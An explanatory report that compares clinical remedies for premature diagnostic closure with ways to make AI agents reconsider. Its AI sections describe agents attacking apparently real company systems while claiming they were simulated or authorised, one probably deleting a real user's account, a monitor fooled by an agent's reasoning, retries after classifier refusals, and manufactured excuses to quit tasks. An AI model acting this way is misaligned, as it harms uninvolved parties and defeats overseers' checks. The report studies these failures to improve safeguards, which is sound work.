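Signs of a real system led Mythos 5 to write that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but its actions hardly changed. In one replay, it noted that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

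Only the flat statement worked, perhaps because it ruled out a replica, whereas a faithful replica could also have more realistic details. A line saying "this isn't a replica" would be unusual on a real server, so Mythos 5 may have read it as an instruction to stop from whoever ran the exercise. Even with the statement, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 had no reason to react to the business record. It already said that the company was real in 89% of its answers, and a long-established company is about as likely as not to have agreed to an exercise. The notice and the operator's note were evidence about permission, which it was wrong about. When the researchers asked it what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise. That chance of attacking an uninvolved company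 should have been enough to stop it, but it raised the question of ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

The influence of an agent's own words is clearest in the research model's results. A single sentence in its reasoning, presented as its own thought, determined what it did in every replay. The neutral sentence had far less effect, so the interruption alone does not explain the result. When asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, so its stated rule of conduct was mostly sound. But in 210 of those 225 answers, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

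### Premature closure or failure to act

The research model comes closest to premature closure in the medical sense, because it settled on a false belief, interpreted later results in light of it, and stopped once that belief changed. Unlike the vasculitis team, it ran many tests before settling on its belief, but afterwards it seldom reconsidered whether the environment was real until it recognised the company. When researchers told the model that it had explained away signs of a real internet and asked whether this was biased, it conceded at least part of the point every time, and in 28% of its answers it concluded that the environment was real. But the question was leading, and Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice suggests that a model may accept criticism whether or not it is right.

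Opus 4.7 settled too early on the belief that it had permission to test a real company's system. When the researchers asked who had authorised the test, it conceded every time that nobody had. Someone who checked only whether it knew its target was real would have missed this mistaken belief.

Premature closure describes only part of what went wrong with Mythos 5. The model stopped treating the question about its situation as open, probably in part because of its own earlier text. But when edited evidence reopened the question, the model was no more likely to hold back. By contrast, a doctor treating vasculitis who came to suspect a tumour would be expected to order a biopsy before continuing the treatment. An agent that stops only when it is nearly certain of doing harm can continue doing it after its doubts return, so it also needs a rule for how to act while unsure.

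## Checklists, reflection and time-outs for clinicians

Forced reconsideration is any step that makes someone reopen a conclusion. Medical researchers have tried many forms of it, mostly on students and trainee doctors reading written cases. The same name can cover very different procedures, so it is more useful to sort the remedies by what the clinician has to do than by name. The table shows what five remedies might have involved for the team that mistook a brain tumour for vasculitis.

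| What the clinician does | In the vasculitis case |
|---|---|
| Learns about biases | The doctors attend a seminar on premature closure some weeks before they meet the patient |
| Pauses | After another bad scan, the team stops and asks whether the diagnosis still holds |
| Lists alternatives | Someone writes down what else could cause growing masses in the brain |
| Looks for findings that do not fit | The team notes that the masses grew despite treatment |
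| Consults a disease-specific list | The team goes through a standard list of causes of brain masses, which includes tumours |

### Teaching clinicians about bias

A cognitive forcing strategy is a mental rule that clinicians use to counter a particular bias. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, taught such strategies to 145 final-year medical students in a 90-minute seminar. A control group of 46 students was given that time for private study. The seminar covered two errors: stopping at the first diagnosis when there is a second, and choosing a common diagnosis because it comes easily to mind (availability bias). More than three weeks later, an exam tested the students on six cases, each with an X-ray or an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity).

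| Result | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Gave the correct, uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The exam question used the word "diagnosis(es)", which may have led students in both groups to realise there could be more than one and so hidden an effect of the training. The trial could also have missed any benefit smaller than about 20 percentage points. The researchers trained the first eight groups of students to come through the emergency department and used the next three as controls, rather than randomising them. In the cases with only one diagnosis, 76.5% of the trained students and 55% of the controls found it, but that gap could be due to the training or to a difference between the groups.

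One short session for beginners is arguably a weak test of such training, and Sherbino and colleagues raise similar objections. Beginners may already reason slowly and deliberately, which would leave few intuitive errors to correct. The cases may also have been too simple to need a strategy, although the students missed the uncommon diagnosis more than half the time. The delay before the exam does not fully explain the result. In an earlier pilot by Sherbino, Yip and colleagues, which had no proper control group, 47 of 56 students took the test immediately, and the researchers still concluded that students applied the strategies poorly.

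Other studies had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors misdiagnosed fewer written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites a non-randomised study of final-year medical students in which those taught about biases did better than the controls.

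*Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies of interventions, six of them educational. Three of these measured what students knew about biases or how they described their thinking, and all three found gains. The other three measured diagnostic accuracy, reliance on mental shortcuts or the ability to spot errors, and found no significant effect, which suggests that learning about bias doesn't necessarily improve diagnosis.

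Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, advise teachers to drop debiasing altogether and instead build students' knowledge through many contrasting cases. They cite an experiment in which students who learned to read ECGs from a mixture of conditions were about 50% more accurate on a new test. But their claim that no evidence supports teaching debiasing is too strong, because the results are mixed. They also describe the 2014 trial, which two of them helped to run, as randomised.

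### Pausing and looking again

A diagnostic time-out is a deliberate pause in which clinicians review a working diagnosis. Little direct evidence supports the practice. Lambe and colleagues mention time-outs among the strategies experts have proposed, but the trials they reviewed tested other remedies. *Diagnostic Reboot* (2021) proposes a way to re-examine hospital patients' diagnoses but acknowledges that data from real inpatient care are lacking.

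Experiments on slowing down suggest that extra time alone achieves little. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) describes two studies in which residents who could take as long as they liked were no more accurate than residents told to be quick. However, they spent only about 20 seconds longer on each case, so the studies barely tested the effect of a time-out. Pelaccia and colleagues cite an experiment that allowed between 1 and 20 seconds for each diagnosis. With more time, participants caught slightly more real abnormalities but also reported more false ones, so their accuracy hardly changed between 5 and 20 seconds.

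Correct diagnoses also tend to be faster. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 117 residents took an average of 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach an incorrect one. A doctor who finds a case hard will probably both take longer and be wrong more often, so this doesn't mean that slowing down causes errors.

Reviewing a diagnosis after making it helps somewhat more. Mamede and Schmidt report that dermatologists improved by about 10% when they had to review each of their diagnoses. In another experiment, physicians could choose which diagnoses to review. Their initial diagnoses averaged 1.20 points out of 2, which left plenty to correct, but they reopened only 8% of them. They chose weaker diagnoses, which improved from an average of 0.64 points to 0.90, but they reopened so few that their overall average rose only to 1.22. An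 optional pause is least likely to help doctors who have settled on a diagnosis, because they see no reason to use it.

### Structured reflection

In *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (2022), Mamede and Schmidt describe a procedure that tells clinicians what to do with a second look. The clinician:

1. reads the case and writes down the most likely diagnosis;
2. lists the findings that support it;
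3. lists the findings that speak against it;
4. lists the findings she would expect if it were right but that are missing;
5. names an alternative in case the first diagnosis is wrong, and repeats steps 2 to 4 for it and for any further alternatives;
6. ranks the diagnoses by likelihood and chooses one.

They illustrate it with a 48-year-old man who suddenly began coughing and struggling for breath while climbing stairs, with a feeling of tightness in his chest. He had had two similar attacks that month, both during physical work, and felt well in between. He had smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years before stopping, and his father had died of a heart attack at 60. The doctors heard wheezing in both lungs. His blood oxygen was low during the attack and normal afterwards, and his chest X-ray was clear. A fourth-year medical student worked through the case and produced an analysis along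 these lines:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but missing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, tight chest, attacks that follow exertion and pass | His age when it began, no allergies, no family history | Visible use of extra breathing muscles, slow breathing out | 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness, tight chest, minor ECG changes | Clear X-ray, normal neck veins | Coughing blood, a risk factor such as long immobility | 2 |
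| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lasting lung damage, often from smoking) | Long-term smoking, middle age, wheezing | Symptoms come and go | Persistent cough, phlegm | 3 |

The student still ranked asthma first but now had a list of weak points in that diagnosis and a dangerous alternative to rule out. Through reflection, however, clinicians can test only the diagnoses they think of. None of the three in this example is a heart problem, although the tightness came on with exertion and the man's father had died of a heart attack.

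Experiments have found large benefits from structured reflection on hard cases. In one that Mamede and Schmidt describe, it made residents more than 35% more accurate on complex cases than quick, intuitive diagnosis did, but made no difference on simple ones. Quick diagnosis is a weak baseline, though, because doctors would normally think longer about a difficult patient.

Mamede and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tried to mislead 36 medical residents before asking them to reflect. The residents evaluated the diagnoses of six cases and then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses. They then went through those four again using structured reflection.

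| Residents | Other cases, quick diagnosis | Similar cases, quick diagnosis | Similar cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in their first year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| 18 in their second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The scores are out of 4. Second-year residents did worse on the similar cases, as expected from availability bias, and reflection recovered most of the loss. First-year residents did better on the similar cases, which the bias cannot explain. Reflection helped both groups, but no group simply looked at the cases again, so the second look alone may have caused the improvement. The experiment with 117 residents used the same method to induce the bias and found no significant effect.

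A study of almost 400 clinicians found no benefit from a similar procedure, in which they had to name the three most likely diagnoses and then list what supported each one and what it left unexplained. Mamede and Schmidt reply that alternatives should emerge one at a time, as the clinician confronts findings that do not fit, rather than all at the start. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to compare different instructions. If they are right, reflection may not help doctors who have already listed several possibilities, as many do with a difficult case.

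The favourable results also come largely from one group of researchers. Lambe and colleagues rated structured reflection the most consistently successful remedy based on five studies, four of them by overlapping teams. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* found that kidney specialists and trainees in the field did better when they analysed their initial diagnoses. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (2023) cites an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct errors caused by availability bias.

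### General warnings and disease-specific lists

One general debiasing checklist includes questions about the clinician's own thinking, such as "was my judgment affected by any other bias?" A differential diagnosis checklist instead lists diseases that could cause the patient's symptoms. In a study of medical students that Lambe and colleagues reviewed, the differential diagnosis checklist improved accuracy compared with intuitive diagnosis, but the debiasing checklist did not.

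*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of a general tool with volunteer medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America. The participants solved online cases written to induce bias, with or without the tool. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, they believed the tool worked, but it did not make them more accurate. Clinicians' opinion of a remedy is therefore poor evidence that it helps.

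General warnings probably fail because they do not point to the error. Zwaan and colleagues recruited physicians with an interest in diagnostic error, and even they agreed no better than chance on which biases a doctor had shown. A doctor is unlikely to judge her own biases more reliably. A list that names the missed disease gives her something to check against the patient. Such a list could have helped the 47 family physicians who gave only a muscular explanation for symptoms that might have come from the heart.

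In another experiment in the review by Lambe and colleagues, researchers warned doctors that a case might contain misleading details, but the warning made no difference. Doctors who reconsidered their diagnosis after the researchers removed the misleading detail became significantly more accurate. On a ward, nobody knows in advance which detail is misleading, but a doctor can still ask what she would think if she had never heard of one particular finding, which is a more specific task than watching out for bias.

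Studying specific diseases in advance can also help. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede et al., 2020), 91 residents compared look-alike diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, and received feedback on their answers. A week later, the researchers tried to bias them towards hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then tested them on cases that resembled one or the other. On the cases targeted by the bias, residents who had studied the relevant diseases averaged 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for the others. The lesson helped, but even the prepared residents got most of these cases wrong.

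The pooled evidence supports specific tools less strongly than these comparisons do. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 controlled studies of tools for use during diagnosis. After excluding three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand, Staal and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of clinicians with a tool would score above the average of those without one. They call the effect small but clinically important, and they found no factor that distinguished the more effective tools. With so few studies of each kind, they could easily have missed a real difference between specific and general tools.

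### When a second look makes things worse

Reconsidering can lead a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. The experiment in which reflection helped residents with complex cases also tested medical students, who did worse on those cases after reflecting than when they answered intuitively. The students did better on simple cases after reflecting. Mamede and Schmidt conclude that reflection helps when a case is hard enough to cause mistakes but the clinician knows enough to correct them.

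The effect of reconsidering also depends on how often the first answer is right:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of these corrected) − (share right at first × share of these spoiled)

Suppose a second look corrects 20% of wrong diagnoses and changes 5% of right ones to wrong ones. These rates are invented, but the table shows why the same procedure could help in one setting and harm in another.

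| Right at first, out of 100 | Corrected | Spoiled | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 3 | 65 |
| 80 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 90 | 2 | 4.5 | 87.5 |

The top row may be realistic for the difficult or misleading cases that researchers often choose. In practice, about 85% to 90% of diagnoses are correct, so to improve accuracy, a compulsory second look at every patient would have to make very few correct diagnoses wrong. But missing a tumour is far worse than doing an unnecessary scan, so a second look that slightly lowers the number of correct diagnoses could still be worthwhile if it catches the most dangerous errors.

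Looking for more findings without a diagnosis in mind can also mislead. In experiments that Mamede and Schmidt reviewed, students who had to list every relevant feature of an ECG before giving a diagnosis were no more accurate than students who relied on its similarity to earlier examples, and they noted more features that suggested wrong diagnoses. Students who made a diagnosis first and then checked it against a list of features did better than either group.

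### From written cases to wards

Only one of the 28 studies that Lambe and colleagues reviewed took place in a hospital. Doctors there used checklists during their shifts and tended to consider more diagnoses, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lambe and colleagues cite evidence that written cases reliably detect differences in doctors' real performance, but this does not establish that a remedy tested on written cases will work on a ward.

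A written case usually contains all the information needed for the correct diagnosis, so rereading it can be enough to find an overlooked clue. A doctor on a ward also has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. In the veterans' hospitals, an early mention of heart failure was associated with less testing for blood clots. Reflecting on the chart would not reveal the result of a scan nobody had ordered, although the step of listing missing findings might lead someone to order it.

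Doctors also have to decide when to reflect. In an editorial on the 2010 experiment, the physicians Stephen Pauker and John Wong wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" (quoted in Reuters Health, *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). They added that the study did not explain how to recognise when a mental shortcut has become a harmful bias. Mamede and Schmidt point to research suggesting that physicians have some sense of when their answers are wrong. The physicians who reopened only 8% of their diagnoses had that sense but seldom acted on it. Hospitals could instead require a review after a visible event, such as a failed treatment or a patient's return, but that rule would need its own trial.

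### Time, evidence or a named alternative

More time is not enough if clinicians spend it going over the same thoughts. In one experiment, residents examined a mannequin that simulated heart and lung conditions, made a diagnosis and then checked it with a list of the main steps of a heart examination. The check helped those who could examine the mannequin again, but not those who had to rely on their memory of it. The mannequin had not changed, so the residents needed only to return to the same evidence and notice what they had missed or misread.

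This may explain why, in a study Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge, going through a case a second time improved diagnoses as much as the full reflection procedure did. Participants who reread a written case have the findings in front of them. But in a study of ECGs, doctors who checked their diagnoses without guidance did not improve, whereas those with a list of key features did. Doctors have to find the abnormalities in an ECG themselves, while a written case describes them, so a second look at an ECG may help only those who know what to look for.

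A named alternative can provide that direction. In two of the studies that Lambe and colleagues reviewed, instructions to consider other diagnoses improved accuracy, and in one of them participants also got better at judging how confident to be. The study of almost 400 clinicians shows that naming alternatives does not always help, perhaps because clinicians tend to list diagnoses they would have considered anyway. A disease-specific list can add diagnoses they had not thought of, but only those its writer included.

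Clinicians can correct some errors only with new evidence. In the vasculitis case, the first biopsy had shown inflammation, and further reflection on that result could not have proved there was a tumour. A checklist or a time-out could at most have led the team to order the second biopsy sooner.

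## Ways to make agents reconsider

Interrupting an agent to ask about its conclusion is the closest equivalent to a diagnostic time-out. Anthropic interrupted the models from the 2026 incidents in this way with follow-up questions. The table shows their replies side by side.

### Asking the agent about its conclusion

| Model | What the researchers asked | How it replied |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Why it was continuing, once it had admitted some chance of real harm | Went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases; stopped or cut back in 7% |
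| Research model | Whether it was biased to accept signs of a simulation and explain away signs of a real system | Conceded at least part of the point every time and all of it in 60% of answers; changed its conclusion in 28% |
| Opus 4.7 | Who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system | Gave up its claim to be authorised every time, after making that claim in 75% of answers |

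The question to Opus 4.7 may have worked best because the model could check the transcript, which contained no such permission. Asking Mythos 5 why it was continuing invited it to defend itself. But these were different models in different situations, so the wording may not explain the difference in results. The question to Opus 4.7 also hinted at the answer, because part of it was about what the model should do if it could not name a specific grant of permission.

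Asking an agent what authorises its actions does not always make it reconsider. When the researchers asked the early Opus 4.6 what entitled it to enter other organisations' machines, it always replied that the exercise did. Opus 4.7 gave much the same answer at first, and abandoned it only when asked whether the permission extended to a real company.

Anthropic also found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often gets a different answer from a pointed one such as "Are you connected to the real internet?", though it does not say which kind gets more accurate answers. In clinical trials, a list of possible diseases helped students more than general warnings about bias. Like such a list, a pointed question offers specific possibilities to consider, but someone has to know which ones to include. The people running the exercises believed their agents were offline, so they had no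 reason to ask about the real internet. They could still have used a standing list of questions, such as "Who owns this system?" and "Which instruction permits this action?" Since a reminder about scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns, an agent would probably have to answer these questions just before each risky step.

An admission may also come too late to matter. In one exchange published by Anthropic, Opus 4.7 first estimated a 95% probability that it was authorised. After the follow-up question, it listed things it should not have done, including a request that had probably deleted a real user's account, and stopped looking for the flag. By then it had lost access to the company's system, so it had little to lose by stopping.

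Newer models admit bias much more readily. Anthropic showed several models the incident transcripts, presented as the model's own work, and asked whether the reasoning was biased. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said yes in nearly 100% of answers on every transcript, while Mythos 5 said yes in about 23% of answers about its own work. The newer models were judging steps another model had taken, which is probably easier than judging their own. Anthropic reports no comparison with transcripts whose reasoning was sound, so the high rates could reflect good judgement or a habit of agreeing with criticism.

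### Correct answers lost under challenge

A model that tends to agree with users may abandon a correct answer when challenged. *Certainty robustness* (2026) says that when a user asks "Are you sure?", a good model should defend a correct answer and back down only if it has made a mistake. The two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) fell far short of this. Under pushback, they changed 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. At these rates, challenging every answer would lower accuracy unless fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were right.

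The models may have treated the challenge as a sign that they were wrong, which is often reasonable when a person asks. But if software sends an agent the same question every ten steps, whatever the agent has done, the question is no evidence of a mistake, and an agent that changes its mind because of it has over-updated.

Stronger models can gain from reviewing their choices, though by very different amounts. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether recommendations still held when the simulator behind them contained errors, and then reviewed their choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and changed 10 correct ones to wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong, a net gain of only two. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations it had wrongly abandoned at first, so a review can also undo over-updating.

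The form of a challenge also affects how models respond. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays with eleven frontier models, comparing each challenged run with a matched run without the challenge. Some challenges asserted the opposite answer and others only expressed doubt. The models that changed their answers most under one kind were not generally those that did so most under the other. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. Pressure also shifted yes-or-no answers towards "no", which may have contributed to Opus 4.7's change of answer about its authority.

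Many tests cover only one side of this trade-off. *Who Flips?* (2026), for instance, challenges correct answers with arguments for wrong ones but does not test whether a good argument can correct a wrong answer, so a model could score perfectly by never changing its answer.

Asking an agent how sure it is may not reveal that pressure has led it into a mistake. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined cases in which pressure made a model abandon a correct answer. The pressure raised the probability the model gave the wrong option from 0.06 to 0.85, so the model was about as confident in its mistake as it had been in the correct answer, which it first gave a probability of 0.90.

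When an agent changes a belief about its situation, the direction of the change matters more than how often it happens. An agent that wrongly comes to think a practice shop is real wastes an exercise, but one that is talked out of a correct belief that the shop is live loses customers' orders. An agent that readily changes its mind could therefore be dangerous if it also trusts false assurances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is readier than Opus 5, and about as ready as Mythos 5, to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

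### Predicting a result and checking it

Questions like these interrupt an agent from outside. The remedy that Wang and colleagues devised for belief inertia, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes reconsideration part of every step. In their household example, an agent looking for a knife has just moved to a coffee table and received a list of the things on it. The agent then:

1. estimates, by writing down what it expected from its last action (to find out whether there is a knife on the table);
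2. verifies, by comparing this with the result (the list includes a knife);
3. updates, by rewriting its belief (there is no knife on the desk, shelf or side table, but there is one on the coffee table).

It chooses its next action on the basis of this written belief, which replaces most of the transcript.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld and VirtualHome) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). They added it to prompts for DeepSeek V3.2, a large open-weight model, and to the training of two small Qwen models. The prompted agent in the table already used ReAct, a common format in which an agent writes its reasoning before each action. "Seen" tasks resemble those used in training, and "unseen" ones are new.

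| Agent | Tasks | Success without the method | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct prompt | ALFWorld, seen | 55.7% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct prompt | ScienceWorld, unseen | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised fine-tuning | ALFWorld, seen | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised fine-tuning | ScienceWorld, seen | 19.9% | 49.0% |

Across all tests, the method raised success by an average of 3.3 percentage points with prompting and 10.4 with training. The smallest gain, 0.7 points, is one extra success if the researchers used ALFWorld's standard set of 140 seen tasks. The largest gains started from a very weak baseline. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no belief checks, the same small model reached 53.6% on the seen ScienceWorld tasks, more than it reached with fine-tuning and belief checks. Some of the fine-tuned model's gain may also have come from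 the extra reasoning in its training examples rather than from the checks.

The results are more encouraging when Estimate-Verify-Update is compared with generic reflection. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek completed 49.8% of the ALFWorld tasks with Estimate-Verify-Update and 46.3% when told to reflect several times at each step. Repeated reflection also used slightly more reasoning tokens. The ordinary ReAct agent completed 47.6% of what appears to be the same set of tasks, so repeated reflection may not have helped at all. This fits the clinical evidence that a pause alone does little.

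Wang and colleagues credit the prediction because it gives the agent something definite for the result to contradict. However, in their formulas, the model already has the new result in its input when it writes the estimate. The estimate is therefore more a recollection of what the agent expected than a prediction, and the result could influence it. Software could prevent this by asking the model for its prediction before running the action.

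The method lengthens the output of each step, from 41 to 153 tokens in a test with the 3-billion-parameter model. But the reasoning time the researchers measured per task fell from 231.8 to 175.4, because the written belief is shorter than the full transcript and the agent needed fewer steps. However, if the agent writes a false belief and drops the observations behind it, later steps have less evidence to correct it with. The agent playing Pokémon had this problem with its false notes.

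The method also depends on clear observations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A knife is either on the list or not, but evidence about whether a system is real is rarely so simple. Suppose the shop agent already believes it is in a detailed simulation. It will predict realistic orders and plausible customers, and every result will match. To learn anything, it has to work out what it would expect to see if the shop were real and if it were simulated, then look for something on which the two predictions differ.

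### Looking for disproof

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompt can make models look for evidence that could prove their guesses wrong. It adapted a 1960 psychology experiment in which people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. The actual rule was that the numbers ascend, so testing 1, 2, 3, which breaks the suspected rule, would also have got a "yes" and exposed the mistake.

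In the version for models, the model states a guess and tests a new set of three numbers in each of 45 rounds. The researchers compared the standard instructions with two prompts based on remedies for people. With the "opposites" prompt, the model has to reverse a property of its last test, for example by following ascending numbers with descending ones. With the "two rules" prompt, it has to find one rule for the sets that fit and another for those that don't. This prompt also replaces "yes" and "no" with two neutral labels, so that a set that doesn't fit no longer sounds like a failure.

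The table averages the success rates that Jhaveri and colleagues report for each model. Three Qwen3 models appear in both rows because the researchers ran them with and without reasoning.

| Models | Standard prompt | "Opposites" prompt | "Two rules" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reasoned before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answered directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The researchers report the benefit as a rise from 42% to 56%, which matches the average for the reasoning models alone. Models that answered directly did slightly better with one prompt and slightly worse with the other. Both prompts usually made models run more tests that conflicted with their current guess. Reasoning by itself did not have this effect. It raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, but the model's ratio of conflicting to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

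The game favours this remedy because its hidden rules are mostly broad, and a broad rule is hard to find by testing only examples that fit a narrower guess. Jhaveri and colleagues note that when the true rule is narrower than the guess, a confirming test can expose the mistake just as well. The scoring also hides any harm from excessive doubt, because a game counts as a success if the model names the correct rule at any point, even if it later abandons that rule.

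Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models on responses produced under the "opposites" prompt, so that they would seek disproof without being reminded. The trained models also did better at working out which objects switch on a machine, a different task, although prompting helped more there. On hard maths problems, the researchers told the models when an answer was wrong and let them retry up to five times. The trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% for the untrained version. A model four times as large improved only from 73% to 80% with training, which could easily be chance. These totals include first attempts, so they do not measure self-correction alone. The models also retried only after wrong answers, so they could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

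To try to disprove its belief, the shop agent would look for live payment credentials or ask the operator for the name of the test system. An agent with real tools also has to choose tests that do no harm. Deleting an order to see whether anyone complains would be informative, but it would harm a customer.

### Review by a fresh instance

A fresh instance has no earlier remarks of its own to defend, and *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this makes it a better reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including code, technical guides and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The score combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

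| What the reviewer could see | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 28.6 |
| The whole original session | 27.1 |
| The finished work and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8 |
| The whole original session and its own first review | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat reviewing twice in the original session, but it did not clearly beat reviewing once there. An earlier version of the paper reported that it beat both, but Song withdrew the claim about the single review after he found that he could not confirm that one set of records was unedited model output. Scores also varied a good deal between runs. The fresh session scored 37.2 in the first run and about 24 in the last. Even the fresh session found only 27% of the planted errors, so its approval is weak evidence that the work is sound.

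Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change only who appears to have made the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in the model's own text or in a user's message. According to Song, the 14 models tested had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning they often failed to correct errors in their own text that they corrected in a user's message. Similarly, in the Google study, Gemma stopped sticking to an answer once the researchers attributed it to another model. The 14 models did not reason before answering, so current agents may have a smaller blind spot.

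An agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript past a monitor, a separate model that looks for dangerous actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have been a mistake in the research model's case, because the monitor caught that incident only through the model's remarks about the harm it was causing. A reviewer could therefore judge the actions and results first, then read the reasoning.

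To be useful, a review has to change what the agent does next. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a mode in which a classifier checks each proposed action and explains any refusal to the agent. The classifier would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a refusal, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. In those cases, the refusals blocked Mythos 5 without making it reconsider, which may be enough if the classifier catches every attempt.

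### Permission to stop

An agent may hold on to a convenient belief because it sees no acceptable way to give up. When the research model was allowed to quit without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its target machine. It was allowed to quit only if a fault had made the task impossible, and it had to give a valid reason. When Anthropic replayed the run from a later point, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

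The drop suggests that an exit works best before an agent has found another way forward. By the later point, the model had also begun to find evidence that seemed to support the idea of a simulation, so it may have had less reason to think the task impossible. The instruction also mentioned faults in the environment, which may have helped the model recognise one.

Better evidence may not be enough if the model has no way to exit the task. In another replay, the researchers gave the model only unambiguous signs that the internet was real. It interpreted them correctly and never attacked the targets in front of it, but it always went looking for other targets that might be simulated. Because its task was still unfinished, it remained likely to make the same mistake about the next machine.

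An agent may also use an exit to avoid difficult work. Among the episodes of Mythos 5's training that Anthropic's classifier flagged for biased reasoning, 18.6% involved a manufactured excuse to give up. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. Anthropic does not report how often the research model would have used the exit on a task that it could still complete. If the agent must give a reason for exiting, the operator can check it, but an agent that can rationalize continuing can presumably rationalize giving up too.

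### Training agents to accept failure

During training, developers can also reward a model for stopping. Anthropic takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to bypass the obstacle. To test the effect, the researchers continued training a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, using a wider range of such alignment tasks. They compared it with the released model on the simulated test of biased reasoning, where lower scores are better.

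| Model | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| The same model, continued with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5, as released | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 |

The first three rows are the best evidence that this training works, since both later versions were trained from the same starting point. The released model also improved, so the extra tasks account for only part of the fall from 5.2 to 2.8. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ from Mythos 5 in many other ways, so their scores cannot show which change helped. But Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning when it trained these two models, so it had not tuned them to this test.

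Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out. It doubted their quality, and weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazier. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without, and staff found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and no longer believes that they were a major cause of laziness.

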